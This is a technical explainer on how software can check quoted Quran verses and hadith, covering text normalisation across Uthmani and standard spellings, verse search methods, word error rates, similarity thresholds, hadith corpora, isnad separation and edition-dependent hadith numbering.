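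Repeated verses also complicate checking, because the same wording can have several correct references. The question "Which of your Lord's blessings will you both deny?" occurs 31 times in surah 55, word for word. If an answer quotes it without a number, any neighbouring verses it quotes may show which occurrence is meant. If the answer gives a number, the checker needs only to confirm that the verse at that number has those words, and it should accept any of the 31. A program that searches by wording, keeps the first result (55:13) and then compares references would wrongly reject the other 30.

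Short quotations are ambiguous for the same reason. Elnawasany found that 1,030 verses, or 16.5% of the Quran, share their first four words with at least one other verse once spelling differences are removed. The most common opening, "O you who believe", begins 88 verses in 20 surahs. If an answer quotes only those words and cites 2:153, the quotation matches the cited verse, but it would also match any of the other 87.

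## How does a program compare a quoted verse with the standard text?

A program that checks a quoted verse has to find the verse the writer meant and then compare the two texts. Both tasks are difficult because the Quran has two spelling systems, many writers leave out the diacritics, and one wrong word can make a quotation look like a different verse. Computer scientists were already working on these problems in 2012 because websites contained many faulty verses.

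### Methods from before chatbots

Alshareef and El Saddik (2012), in *A Quranic quote verification algorithm for verses authentication*, proposed an automatic way to check Quran quotations against the original. Alshareef (2013), in *Design and Development of a Quote Validation Tool for Arabic Scripts*, describes a program that deletes the diacritics and the pause marks for reciters, and rewrites the four forms of the letter alef as one. The program then looks for a complete verse identical to the simplified quotation. If it finds none, it searches for the most similar verse, and if that fails too, it reports the quotation as distorted.

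Simplifying the text helps. Alshareef entered 20 verses, with all their signs, into five Quran search engines. Four found nothing, and the fifth returned more than 1,000 results for 18 of the verses. Alshareef's program found all 20. It also sorted 750 random quotations without a mistake, including 115 that Alshareef had altered by hand. But it can't detect a wrong vowel, because it deletes the vowels before comparing the texts.

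El-Sakka, in *Real-Time Interactive Verification of Quran Words in the Web Contents*, built a web browser service that checked phrases on websites against the Hafs reading. Alsmadi and Zarour (2017), in *Online Integrity and Authentication Checking for Quran Electronic Versions*, used hashing, a technique from computer security. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. This works well for checking that nobody has tampered with a complete digital Quran. It is much less useful for a quotation, because a hash shows only that two texts differ, not whether the difference is a missing vowel mark or an invented verse.

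Hakak, Kamsin and colleagues (2017), in *Diacritical Digital Quran Authentication Model*, objected to deleting the diacritics and compared every character, including diacritics. Their program rejected all four modified verses they tried. However, one appears to be verse 2:2 with only its diacritics missing, which most Arabic readers would call a correct quotation.

A year later, in *Residual-based approach for authenticating pattern of multi-style diacritical Arabic texts*, Hakak, Kamsin and colleagues (2018) made a table of letters and signs that differ between Uthmani and standard spelling. They used it to convert Uthmani verses to standard spelling, then looked for exact matches in a standard text. The program recognised 871 of 1,000 genuine verses and wrongly rejected the other 129. The test included no altered verses, so it doesn't show how many errors the program would miss.

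Many of the 129 failed because some words have an extra alef in one spelling. No table of letters can fix this, because a rule that corrects the letter in one verse would make it wrong in others.

### Making the two spellings match

Elnawasany got around this by converting whole words. The resulting program, a recitation validator, checks people's spoken recitation of the Quran. Speech recognition software transcribes what they say, and the validator finds the verse and points out mistakes. In *Muslim*, Elnawasany (2026) describes the Arabic voice assistant that uses the validator. The same method could check a chatbot's quotations, which are also text, although a chatbot's mistakes may differ from a reciter's.

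The validator doesn't use a language model, so the same input always gives the same result. By contrast, *Automated Authentication of Quranic Verses Using BERT* (Alam, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to judge whether a verse is authentic. A model that only labels a verse genuine or false can't show the user which word is wrong.

Elnawasany's list of 2,290 word pairs deals with the small alef, U+0670, which standard spelling sometimes replaces with a full alef and sometimes drops. Elnawasany tested two widely used Arabic toolkits, PyArabic and CAMeL Tools. Their functions for removing diacritics always delete the small alef, which gives the correct standard form for only 359 of the 2,290 words, or 15.7%. Always writing a full alef instead would do better, but would be right for at most 58%.

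To make the list, Elnawasany's program lined up Tanzil's Uthmani and standard texts. In 5,813 verses, the two texts have the same number of words, so the program paired the words in order. In the other 423, it matched the longest runs of shared words and then paired the remaining words by similarity, allowing one Uthmani word to match up to three standard ones. Only two words had more than one standard form, and the program kept the more common form of each. It left out one other word because the two texts didn't line up clearly.

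The list is part of a longer process called normalisation, which rewrites both texts in a common simplified form. Elnawasany describes seven steps:

1. Put the characters into a standard Unicode form. A doubled letter with a vowel has two marks, for instance, and different files may store them in a different order.
2. Look up each word that has a small alef and replace it with the standard form from the list.
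3. Delete the diacritics and recitation signs.
4. Convert any small alef that remains because its word wasn't on the list. It becomes a full alef, except after four particular letters, where the program deletes it.
5. Rewrite every form of alef as a plain alef, and reduce a hamza that sits on another letter to a plain hamza.
6. Delete a hamza that comes directly before an alef, and merge two similar forms of the letter *y*.
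7. Delete everything that isn't Arabic, along with any extra spaces.

The Uthmani and standard spellings of "Quran" in 73:4 both become القران. The Uthmani form, ٱلۡقُرۡءَانَ, loses its marks in step 3. Its opening alef becomes a plain one in step 5, and its hamza disappears in step 6 because an alef follows. The standard form, الْقُرْآنَ, also loses its marks in step 3, and its combined hamza and alef becomes a plain alef in step 5.

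After all seven steps, the two spellings are identical for 5,669 of the 6,236 verses, or 90.9%. The other 567 still contain words that the rules don't cover. For example, Uthmani spelling leaves out the *l* after the article in *al-layl* ("the night") and one letter in Dawud (David). About ten words account for 30% of the remaining differences, so a few more rules would remove many of them. It would be simpler to store both spellings of every verse and accept a match with either, which would fail only if a quotation mixed the two.

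Normalisation also removes some real differences. The words *an* ("that") and *in* ("if") differ in Arabic only in a vowel and the position of a hamza. Step 3 deletes the vowel and step 5 deletes the hamza, so a quotation that swapped the two words would match perfectly. A checker should therefore use the normalised text to find the verse, then judge the quotation by its original characters.

### Finding the verse

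Elnawasany's validator has four ways of searching, from strict to loose. It tries each one only if the stricter ones have found nothing.

- **Exact:** The program looks for verses that contain every word of the quotation. The words can be in any order, and the verse can be much longer than the quotation.
- **Morphological:** If a word is missing from a verse, the program accepts a related word with the same dictionary form or root. Most Arabic words come from a root of three consonants, so *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kutub* ("books") both come from *k-t-b*.
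- **Relaxed:** If the quotation has at least three words, the program accepts a verse that contains 60% of them.
- **Fuzzy:** The program compares characters. It moves along each verse in stretches as long as the quotation and gives each stretch a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number in both texts. A score of 0.45 is enough.

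If several verses qualify, the program favours short verses when the quotation covers most of their text. For quotations longer than eight words, it uses a separate procedure that can split the text into several verses.

A program that stops at the first successful search can return the wrong verse. Verse 112:1 is *qul huwa llahu ahad*, "Say: He is God, the One". Suppose someone says *wahid* instead of *ahad*, an easy slip since both words mean "one". The exact search skips 112:1 because that verse doesn't contain *wahid*. But 6:19, a much longer verse, contains all four of the words they said, so the program returns it as an exact match.

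The program never runs the fuzzy search, because the exact search has already produced an answer. The fuzzy search would have favoured the right verse. Without its vowels and hamza, *ahad* has three letters, and *wahid* is the same three with a *w* in front. The normalised quotation has 15 characters including spaces, and the verse has 14. All 14 match, which gives a score of 28/29, or 0.97.

Elnawasany suggests scoring the possible verses and comparing the scores instead of accepting the first exact match. If a chatbot's answer cites 112:1, checking that verse first would also avoid matching the wrong verse.

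A short quotation with no errors can also match several verses, since 16.5% of verses share their first four words with at least one other verse. When someone recites one of these openings, Elnawasany's voice assistant asks the person to continue, but a program that checks a finished answer can't ask for more words.

### Counting the wrong words

Once the validator has chosen a verse, it lines up the two texts and calculates the word error rate, a standard measure in speech recognition:

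word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference text

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. For *qul huwa llahu wahid*, there is one substitution, and the reference text has four words:

(1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25

The rate is 25% if the program compares the quotation with 112:1. It would be over 80% against 6:19, because that verse has more than 30 words and most of them would count as missing. Calculating the rate for both verses before choosing one would have avoided the mistake.

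Elnawasany's validator uses the rate to decide what to tell the person reciting:

| Word error rate | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect |
| Up to 10% | Minor errors, with encouragement |
| Up to 30% | A list of corrections |
| Up to 60% | The verse needs review |
| Over 60% | No answer, because the program has probably found the wrong verse |

These grades make sense for a student but not for a published quotation. One wrong word in a four-word verse gives an error rate of 25%, while the same mistake in a 20-word verse gives 5% and counts as minor. The formula also gives every word equal weight. Leaving "not" out of a 20-word verse could reverse its meaning, but the rate would still be 5%. A checker that followed the IslamicEval rules would need a rate of zero. The rate is still useful for choosing between possible verses and for showing how far a faulty quotation is from its source.

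### How well the validator did on its tests

The validator passed 122 of 124 tests, or 98.4%. That sounds impressive, but few of the hand-written tests are difficult:

| What the tests cover | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and access to the stored Quran | 18 | 18 |
| Correct recitations | 23 | 23 |
| Recitations with errors in the words | 10 | 8 |
| Variations in diacritics | 6 | 6 |
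| Edge cases | 5 | 5 |
| Tests that a program generated from the Quran | 62 | 62 |

Of the 62 hand-written tests, only ten are specifically about wrong or missing words, and the validator failed two of them. The generated tests also include errors, inserted at random by a program, and the validator passed all of these tests. But a random error is unlikely to produce words that all occur together in another verse. People and language models are more likely to replace a word with a similar one, as with *ahad* and *wahid*, so their errors may be harder to handle.

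Both failures involve that pair of words. In one test, the input is *wahid* alone, and the expected answer is 112:1. Any program would struggle with this, since 6:19 does contain the word. The other test, which is more worrying, has all 15 words of surah 112, with *wahid* in the first verse. The validator starts from 6:19, can't match the rest, and reports the whole surah as a recitation of 112:4 with ten extra words. Since 112:4 has five words, the word error rate is 10/5, or 200%. Under its own rules, the validator should have given no answer, yet Elnawasany describes the output as confidently wrong.

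Elnawasany wrote both the validator and the tests, and acknowledges that the tests cover problems that were already known. No test category covers invented verses, which a chatbot checker would regularly encounter.

Elnawasany also tested the validator on real speech. Out of 1,407 things people had said to the voice assistant, the test used only the 34 whose transcripts exactly matched part of a single verse. The validator identified all 34. Exact matches are the easiest cases, so the test doesn't show how well the validator handles mistakes.

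### Comparing the diacritics

A quotation's diacritics can be absent, partial (some writers mark only words that would otherwise be unclear) or wrong. The IslamicEval rules count only wrong diacritics as errors. Normalisation deletes the diacritics from both texts, so the program cannot distinguish a quotation with a wrong vowel mark from one with no vowel marks.

Verse 9:3 is the classic example of the harm that a wrong vowel can do. It says that God disowns the polytheists, and so does His Messenger. Arabic for Nerds, a website on Arabic grammar, explains that the meaning depends on the ending of the last word in the phrase:

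- وَرَسُولُهُ (*wa-rasūluhu*) makes the Messenger a subject, so he disowns the polytheists too.
- وَرَسُولِهِ (*wa-rasūlihi*) puts the Messenger alongside the polytheists, so God appears to disown them both.

The two versions have the same letters. The vowel after the *l* changes the meaning, and the vowel of the final *-hu* or *-hi* changes to match. If a program removes the diacritics before comparing them, the blasphemous version has a word error rate of zero.

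Muslims have long worried about this mistake. Fassberg's *Greek death of Sibawayhi and the origins of Arabic grammar* retells a tenth-century account of the seventh-century scholar Abu al-Aswad. The governor of Basra asked him to write a guide to reciting the Quran correctly, and he declined. Then he overheard someone recite 9:3 as if God were "free of his messenger", and he realised how serious the problem was.

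To catch this error, a program has to keep the diacritics and compare the words position by position. Parallel Quran's *Word Analysis* shows that *wa-rasūlihi* also occurs earlier in 9:3, where the verse announces a proclamation from God and His Messenger and the ending is correct. A program that checked only whether each quoted word appears somewhere in the verse would therefore accept *wa-rasūlihi* in the wrong place.

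A reasonable procedure is to use normalised text to find the verse, align the letters of the original quotation with those of the standard text, and compare the marks on each letter. The program skips letters that have no mark in the quotation, counts a letter as correct if its mark matches the standard text, and reports an error if the mark differs. It should use the standard text that has the same spelling as the quotation, and ignore differences that come only from how files store a sign, such as the two shapes for a consonant without a vowel.

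This procedure counts a wrong vowel as an error even when it doesn't affect the meaning. Arabic for Nerds points out that a third ending in 9:3, *wa-rasūlahu*, would be grammatical and mean much the same as the correct one. A program can't determine this from the marks, but it doesn't need to, because the quotation still differs from the standard text and is therefore a misquotation.

The result should also show whether there were any vowels to check. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR* (2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. It compares the error rates of software that reads text from images of Arabic manuscripts, with and without counting diacritics. Counting them raised the error rates of two AI models, Qwen and Fanar-2, by more than 16 percentage points, but raised the rate of Tesseract, an older program, by only 0.4 points. Tesseract mostly left diacritics out, so its small increase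 doesn't mean it was better at reading them.

A chatbot that never writes vowels could look accurate for the same reason. A checker could avoid this by reporting "the letters match and there are no vowels" separately from "the letters and vowels match".

### Setting the threshold

Any program that accepts inexact matches needs a threshold, a score above which two texts count as the same. With a low threshold, the program accepts faulty quotations, while with a high one it rejects genuine quotations over harmless differences.

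Abdelfttah and colleagues use a threshold of 0.85 to follow a recitation through a surah. Their program counts the edits, meaning the characters that it would have to add, delete or change to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (edits / characters in the recited text)

The score has to be above 0.85. How many wrong characters this allows depends on the length of the text. The last column shows a stricter threshold for comparison:

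| Characters in the text | Wrong characters allowed at 0.85 | Wrong characters allowed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 14 | 4 |

Fourteen characters are enough to replace two or three whole words. But at 0.95, a single typing mistake would stop the program from recognising a short verse.

The misquotation of 112:1 has one wrong character in 15, so it scores 0.93 and passes a threshold of 0.85. That result is right for identifying the verse the speaker meant but wrong for checking whether the quotation is correct. It's therefore better not to use one threshold for both tasks. A checker can use a low threshold to find the verse, then require every word to match before it approves the quotation.

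This doesn't remove the trade-off entirely, because someone still has to decide which differences are only spelling. If the normalisation rules ignore too few differences, the checker will wrongly flag words like *al-layl*, and if they ignore too many, it will miss errors like *an* for *in*. Loose searching can also lead the program to treat an invented verse as a misquotation, because a verse made of common Quranic words may closely resemble a real one.

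Everyday Arabic shares many words and phrases with the Quran, so some false alarms come from text that the writer never meant as a quotation. *Context-Aware Extraction of Quranic References* describes a tool that combines a language model with fixed rules to pick out the expressions that a writer probably intended as Quranic.

Elnawasany found that raising the fuzzy threshold from 0.45 to 0.65 would have increased the validator's score from 122 to 123 out of 124, but kept it at 0.45. The gain came from a single test, which the validator passed only because the higher threshold happened to exclude a wrong verse. Any fuzzy threshold from 0.25 to 0.55 gives the same score as 0.45, and so does any relaxed-search threshold from 40% to 80%. The tests rarely depend on the looser searches, so their results can't be used to determine which thresholds are best.

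An earlier version of the validator had scored the same 123 out of 124 by accident. Elnawasany explains that its fuzzy search relied on optional software that wasn't installed on the test computer. The program logged a warning and skipped the search, and the score went up. The current version needs only Python's standard library.

How useful a checker's warnings are also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model quotes 1,000 verses and gets 980 right. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones will raise 49 false alarms, compared with 20 real errors. If the model got half its verses wrong, the same checker would raise only 25 false alarms, compared with 500 real errors. As models improve, a checker therefore needs a lower rate of false alarms for its warnings to be worth reading.

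## How are hadith wording and collection references checked?

A program that checks Quran quotations searches one text of 6,236 verses. Hadith collections contain hundreds of thousands of reports, many of them versions of one another, and there is no single standard edition. A program can establish at most that the quoted words occur in a particular collection and that the answer names that collection. These checks don't determine whether scholars grade the hadith as authentic.

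### One hadith, many wordings

Muslims call the five basic duties of their religion its pillars, and a famous hadith lists them. UC Davis' *Hadith Network Project Description*, which outlines a research project on the history of hadith, translates three versions. They come from the collections of al-Bukhari, Muslim and al-Tabarani, who died in 870, 875 and 971:

| | Al-Bukhari | Muslim | Al-Tabarani |
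|---|---|---|---|
| First pillar | Testifying that there is no god but God, and that Muhammad is His messenger | God's oneness | Testifying that there is no god but God |
| Second | Prayer | Prayer | Prayer |
| Third | Alms | Alms | Alms |
| Fourth | Pilgrimage | Fasting in Ramadan | Pilgrimage to the holy house |
| Fifth | Fasting in Ramadan | Pilgrimage | Fasting in Ramadan |
| Who heard it from the Prophet | Ibn Umar | Ibn Umar | Jarir |

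Each column is correct for its own collection. A program that stored only al-Bukhari's version would flag Muslim's as a misquotation that shortens the first pillar and swaps the last two. Even a program that searched all of the Six Books might find no match for al-Tabarani's version, because his collection isn't one of the six.

Suppose a chatbot gives al-Bukhari's first pillar but Muslim's order, so its answer matches none of the three versions. The model may have blended two of them. But UC Davis notes that a single report often survives in more than a hundred versions, each with its own isnad, so another collector may have recorded exactly that wording. The program can only report that it didn't find the text in the books it searched, which is much weaker evidence of an error for a hadith than for a verse.

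Versions of a hadith can also differ within one collection. Al-Zubaidi (d. 1488) left repeated hadith out of *al-Tajrid al-Sarih*, his abridgement of Sahih al-Bukhari, but according to Mubarak and colleagues, he kept a repeat if the later occurrence added something useful. A quotation attributed only to "al-Bukhari" could therefore come from either occurrence.

People who write tests can avoid this problem by choosing which hadith to include. *IslamicMMLU* filters out near-identical reports that appear in several collections, and its questions about sources use only hadith that occur in just one of the Six Books. A program that checks chatbot answers has to handle any hadith the chatbot quotes, including those that appear in several collections.

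Grouping the versions of a hadith in advance helps with checking. The *Hadith Knowledge Graph*, a free database on Hugging Face, has 20,745 groups, each containing the versions of one matn from different books. When a quotation nearly matches one version, a program could search the rest of the group for an exact match before reporting an error.

### Where the digital texts come from

People who look up a hadith by hand often use a website. The annotators for the 2025 IslamicEval competition copied their corrected hadith from dorar.net, which has a hadith search page. Sunnah.com shows the major collections in Arabic beside an English translation, and Shamela collects classical Arabic books, including hadith. A program needs data with a more consistent structure than a web page or book, ideally a file with one hadith per record and separate fields for the text, collection and number.

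IslamicEval supplied two files of this kind, one of which contains the Six Books. Teams had to use the data provided, according to the competition's home page, IslamicEval 2025. The sample record that Mubarak and colleagues print has a book ID, a title and the hadith text.

The other file, for a question-answering task, contains al-Zubaidi's abridgement. The book is on Shamela, but the organisers got an offline copy from an Islamic scholar and converted it. The abridgement keeps only one narrator from each isnad. It suits question answering, where one good version is enough, but it would make a poor reference corpus for checking quotations, because a genuine version that al-Zubaidi cut as a repeat would look like an error.

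Researchers have compiled other files, some of them far larger. *Sanadset 650K* (Mghari, Bouras and El Hibaoui, 2022) describes one gathered from hadith websites, and *Rezwan* (2025) describes another processed with large language models. *Multi-IsnadSet (MIDS) for Sahih Muslim Hadith with chain of Narrators* (Farooqi, Malick and Shaikh, 2023) covers a single collection. *Fabricating Holiness* mentions the LK Corpus, which includes English translations and scholars' grades.

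| File | Hadith records | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Zubaidi's abridgement | 2,254 | Sahih al-Bukhari, without most repeats |
| Multi-IsnadSet | 7,748 | Sahih Muslim |
| LK Corpus | About 34,000 | Hadith in Arabic and English |
| Sanadset | 650,986 | 926 books |
| Hadith Knowledge Graph | 715,790 | 425 collections |
| Rezwan | 1.2 million | Books from the digital library Maktabat Ahl al-Bayt |

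A bigger file contains more genuine versions, but it can also have more copying errors. Volunteers typed up the old books that Sanadset draws on and put them online. Mghari and colleagues call the websites trusted but don't name them, so a developer who doubts a record can't compare it with the page it came from. The record does give the book and the hadith number, so the developer can at least look in a printed copy.

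The Hadith Knowledge Graph has more records than Sanadset, though it draws on fewer than half as many books. The two projects must have chosen different books or counted hadith differently, or both, so their totals are weak evidence of which one is more complete.

Part of the text behind *Rezwan* comes from software that reads images of printed pages and can confuse similar Arabic letters. Language models used to process such text could also change words, leaving the reference corpus with the same kind of plausible error that a checker is supposed to catch. A developer would be safer using a corpus like this to find a hadith, then comparing the quotation with a proofread edition.

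Specialists also have complaints about older databases. Many trace hadith to their sources with Shamela and Jawami al-Kalim, a large searchable hadith database. Kasman's *Telaah Akurasi Metode Takhrīj Hadīth Niat dan Penciptaan Manusia* compares the accuracy of both with that of a printed word index. Solihin and Rahman's *The Discourse of E-Research in Hadith* (2025) discusses criticisms of isnad research that relies on the two databases. A Turkish article, *“Cevâmiu’l-kelim” ve “câmiu hâdimi’l-haremeyn” adlı dijital hadis veri tabanları üzerine notlar*, lists fifteen technical flaws in Jawami al-Kalim and one other database.

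The Six Books are the easiest collections to work with. Haque and Islam (2026), in *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, point out that they are well edited, widely digitised and regular in structure. Many other collections exist only as partial or badly scanned text, so a genuine quotation from one of them could match nothing in a checker's files.

### Searching by wording

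The simplest method is substring search. The program removes spelling differences from both texts, as for the Quran, and looks for the whole quotation as an unbroken run of characters inside any stored hadith. A match is strong evidence that the wording is genuine. But a single changed letter makes the search fail, and a failed search does not identify the intended hadith.

Character n-grams are more forgiving. An n-gram is a run of *n* characters, and the program cuts each text into every overlapping run of that length. It then ranks the stored hadith by how many runs they share with the quotation. The hadith about the keys of the unseen, from the 2025 competition's *subtask 1*, shows the effect. The model wrote يعلمهن where the source has يعلمها, so one character differs out of 34, counting spaces:

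| Length of each run | Runs in the quotation | Runs also in the source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 characters | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| 7 characters | 28 | 21 | 75% |

Short runs of characters tolerate errors but also occur by chance in unrelated hadith. Longer runs are more distinctive, but one wrong letter spoils more of them. ElKoumy and colleagues used runs of up to seven characters and weighted each by its rarity, a method called TF-IDF. A phrase like "the Messenger of God said" therefore adds almost nothing to the score, because it would match thousands of hadith.

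The program then showed the best matches to a language model, one at a time, and stopped as soon as the model accepted one. This saves money because the model rarely has to read the whole list. For hadith, though, the accepted version may not be the one in the collection that the answer cites. When the models in the tests made mistakes, they tended to accept false quotations that resembled genuine ones.

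Neither method works well when an answer uses different words for the same idea. In that case, a program can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the program calculates an embedding for the quotation and retrieves the hadith with the closest one. The Hadith Knowledge Graph includes 768-number embeddings produced by a Google Gemini model.

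Embedding search is fast because the program can calculate the embeddings for every stored hadith in advance, but it is imprecise. A second model, called a reranker, can improve the results by reading the quotation alongside each of the top candidates and scoring the pair. Rerankers are too slow to search 650,000 records, but they can easily score twenty candidates.

These methods are good at finding a hadith but bad at judging whether a quotation is exact. The versions of the five pillars hadith mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings would probably be very close to each other and to that of a misquotation that swaps the last two pillars. Mubarak and colleagues report that the HUMAIN team's program handled the two tasks separately. It judged a hadith by exact substring matching. To find a correction, it first tried an exact match, then aligned the longest sequence of characters that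 the two texts share, and it also used a reranker.

### Partial quotations and paraphrases

People often quote only the relevant sentence of a hadith, and many similarity scores penalise this heavily. If an answer correctly quotes seven words from a 60-word hadith, a fuzzy score like the one in Elnawasany's validator, counted in words, gives (2 × 7) / (7 + 60), or about 0.21. An invented 60-word hadith could easily score higher.

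A better method is to calculate both the share of the quotation that occurs in the hadith (here 7/7, or 100%) and the share of the hadith that the quotation covers (here 7/60, or 12%). Together, these figures show that the quotation is an accurate excerpt, which is more useful than a result of "21% similar". The program can then apply its developers' chosen rule for excerpts.

IslamicEval counts an incomplete hadith as wrong, and subtask 3 of the 2026 competition still expects complete hadith as corrections. But it isn't always clear what a complete hadith is. If one collector recorded a saying on its own and another recorded it inside a long conversation, the same sentence is complete in one book and an excerpt in the other.

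A strict program could reject even the organisers' own correction for the keys of the unseen as incomplete. The correction states that there are five keys but names none of them, so it reads like the opening of a longer report.

Paraphrase is even harder to check. "God's oneness" in Muslim's version is more or less a paraphrase of the first pillar in al-Bukhari's. A chatbot that rewords a hadith produces the same kind of difference that the narrators did. The only distinction is that someone recorded the narrators' wording in a collection. A program therefore can't decide from the wording alone whether a difference is acceptable, and has to find a source for it.

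The check also depends on whether the answer presents the words as a quotation. A statement that the Prophet taught Muslims to pray, fast and give alms isn't a quotation, so the program only needs to find a hadith that supports it. If the same words appear in quotation marks after "The Prophet said", they should match a recorded version.

Research on judging hadith automatically provides little guidance on such cases. *Fabricating Holiness* observes that most of it tests programs on hadith taken from books. People need the checks for social media threads, news articles and speeches, where quotations are likely to be shorter and looser.

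### Separating the isnad from the matn

Stored hadith usually begin with the isnad (the chain of narrators), which can distort a comparison with a chatbot's quotation. *Tracing Traditions* (Muther and Smith, 2020) found that isnads averaged 32 words in a range of classical Arabic texts. If a record has an isnad of that length and a 20-word matn (the text of the hadith), a chatbot that quotes only the matn, perfectly, reproduces just 38% of the record's 52 words. The narrators' names would also dominate a search, so an invented saying with a realistic list of narrators could score well against a genuine hadith with the same narrators.

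The isnad and matn look easy to separate because an isnad consists of names joined by a few set expressions, such as حدثنا ("transmitted to us") and "from", and generally ends where the Prophet begins to speak. Mghari and colleagues used regular expressions (text search patterns) to mark the isnad, each narrator and the matn. Some of the websites showed the parts in different colours, which helped.

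The results show no isnad in 159,558 records, about a quarter of the total, and only one narrator in another 56,053. Some of the old books leave the isnad out. The patterns may have missed isnads in other records, but the paper gives no error rate for the splitting, so it's impossible to say how many.

Muther and Smith did measure accuracy, on much more difficult texts. They worked with OpenITI, a library of 4,285 classical Arabic works that includes histories and Quran commentaries as well as hadith. Most of them have no punctuation, and an isnad can begin in the middle of a page. Experts marked 3,071 isnads in extracts from 50 works, and the researchers trained a program to label each word as the start of an isnad, the inside of one, or neither.

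An F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the isnads a program marks are real with how many of the real ones it finds. The program's F1 score was 0.835 when any overlap with a real isnad counted as a success, but only 0.254 when both ends had to be exactly right. The program usually found roughly where an isnad was but seldom marked exactly where it started and stopped.

A second design picked out passages likely to contain an isnad, then searched them for the isnad's opening word. It scored 0.476 for finding that word, compared with 0.432 for the original program and 0.219 for a simple rule that looked for common opening expressions.

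Five human experts who marked the same text also disagreed about the ends. Where their markings overlapped, all five agreed on the starting point 70% of the time and on the end point 53% of the time. Most disagreements were very small. An exact-match score therefore makes the program look worse than it is, because it counts as errors some choices that an expert might also have made.

A quotation checker that requires complete hadith can misjudge a correct quotation if the boundary between the narrator chain and the matn is even slightly off. If the program leaves the last narrator's name in the matn, the quotation will seem to be missing words at the start. If it cuts off the first words of the matn, the quotation will seem to have extra words. Storing the full record and letting the comparison begin anywhere near the boundary would avoid both mistakes.

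Systems separate isnad from matn better in well-edited collections. Haque and Islam conclude that this task has matured faster than any other in the field, and that simple rules and older statistical methods can still compete with newer models on such collections. *Rezwan* reports that experts rated its language models' work on the task 9.33 out of 10, a quality rating that can't be compared directly with an F1 score. *The Prophet said so!* (2024), a study of hadith on Arabic social media, still describes the separation as difficult.

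Chatbot answers are probably easier to split than classical books because they have punctuation and tend to name one narrator, or just a collection, instead of a full chain. Results from the 2026 competition's subtask 1, which labels these parts separately, should show how much easier.

### Checking the collection and the narrator

Once a program has found the matn, it can check the reference. Suppose an answer quotes the hadith of the five pillars in al-Bukhari's wording. If the answer also cites al-Bukhari and names Ibn Umar as the narrator, its wording, collection and narrator all match the version in the table.

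If the answer cites Muslim instead, the result is less clear, because Muslim has the hadith in different words. Hadith scholars regularly credit a report to several collections at once and note whose wording they are using. Rather than reject the citation or approve it without comment, the program could report that Muslim has the hadith in a different wording and show Muslim's wording.

Naming Jarir as the narrator would be wrong for al-Bukhari's version, although Jarir does narrate the hadith in al-Tabarani's collection. Citing a collection that has no version of the hadith would be a plain misattribution, but the program can confirm this only if its file contains the whole collection.

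"Narrated by al-Bukhari" normally means that a hadith is in Sahih al-Bukhari, but he also compiled other books, and hadith in those may not be in the Sahih. If a hadith is missing from the Sahih, a program that stores only the Six Books can't tell whether it is in one of his other books or he never recorded it.

Matching narrators' names is a research problem in itself. The isnad of al-Bukhari's five pillars hadith includes a man called Hanzala. A tenth-century biographical dictionary, translated by UC Davis, lists him as Hanzala ibn Abi Sufyan, also known as Abu Sufyan al-Aswad. A program that compares only letters would treat the two names as two men, and might confuse the second with the name of Hanzala's father.

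Mghari and colleagues found the same problem in Sanadset, where some narrators appear under different forms of their names. *Linking Hadith Narrator Identities Across Heterogeneous Arabic Biographical Databases* (2026) describes a method for matching narrators across biographical databases. The number of narrators to match is large. A UC Davis database contains 49,845 of them, along with 628,237 versions of hadith.

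Researchers have trained programs to identify which narrator a name in an isnad refers to, often using artificial isnads because labelling real ones is slow. Haque and Islam report that one such program, by Mahmoud and colleagues, did noticeably worse on real isnads than on artificial ones. Chatbot answers mostly name the person who heard the Prophet, so a simpler approach may be enough for them. A developer could list the alternative names of the best-known of these people.

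The names in a database can also be wrong. Historians use isnads to work out when and where a report originated, and their methods assume that the names are correct, but there are far too many isnads to check by hand. *Verifying Source Citations in the Hadith Literature* (Syed et al., 2019) presents computational and statistical methods that automatically detect and correct some of the accidental mistakes in the names in Jawami al-Kalim's isnads.

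Syed and colleagues made an early attempt at verifying sources by computer, on a narrower problem than checking a chatbot's citations. They looked for errors in the reference text itself, which a quotation checker usually treats as correct when it looks for errors in an answer. If the isnad in the checker's database has the wrong name, the checker will flag an answer that has the right one.

The 2025 competition ignored narrators and hadith numbers, while the 2026 edition scores both isnads and claimed sources. But its subtask 2 skips both when the matn is wrong, so an answer that changes one word of a hadith gets no credit for citing the right collection, even though the citation would lead a reader to the correct wording.

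### Why hadith numbers disagree

A reference such as "al-Bukhari, 1200" is less precise than a Quran reference because the numbering depends on the edition. Modern editors assigned the numbers and made different decisions about what to count.

Repeated versions cause much of the disagreement. Suppose a collector gives the five pillars hadith three times in a row, with three isnads, and 15 other hadith come before it. One editor treats the three as a single hadith, and another numbers each separately. A third starts again from 1 in every book, as editors call the large thematic divisions of a collection, and the hadith falls in the second book, after ten hadith in the first:

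| | One number per hadith | One number per isnad | Numbering within each book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pillars, first isnad | 16 | 16 | Book 2, no. 6 |
| Five pillars, second isnad | 16 | 17 | Book 2, no. 7 |
| Five pillars, third isnad | 16 | 18 | Book 2, no. 8 |
| The next hadith | 17 | 19 | Book 2, no. 9 |

In this invented example, number 17 is the hadith after the five pillars in one edition and a version of the five pillars in another. The gap between the two numberings is small here, but it grows with every group of repeats, so by the end of a long collection the same hadith's numbers can differ by hundreds or more.

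Abridgements add another numbering system. Al-Zubaidi's abridgement of Sahih al-Bukhari has 2,254 hadith, so a citation of number 3000 can't refer to it, and a hadith from late in the full collection must have a far lower number in the abridgement. A model trained on both could give the number from one with the title of the other.

Sunnah.com prints more than one reference for many hadith, including an overall number and a position within the book. A checker could likewise store every known number for each hadith and accept a citation that uses any of them, provided the text at that number matches the quotation. As with verse numbers, it should name the edition when it reports a number.

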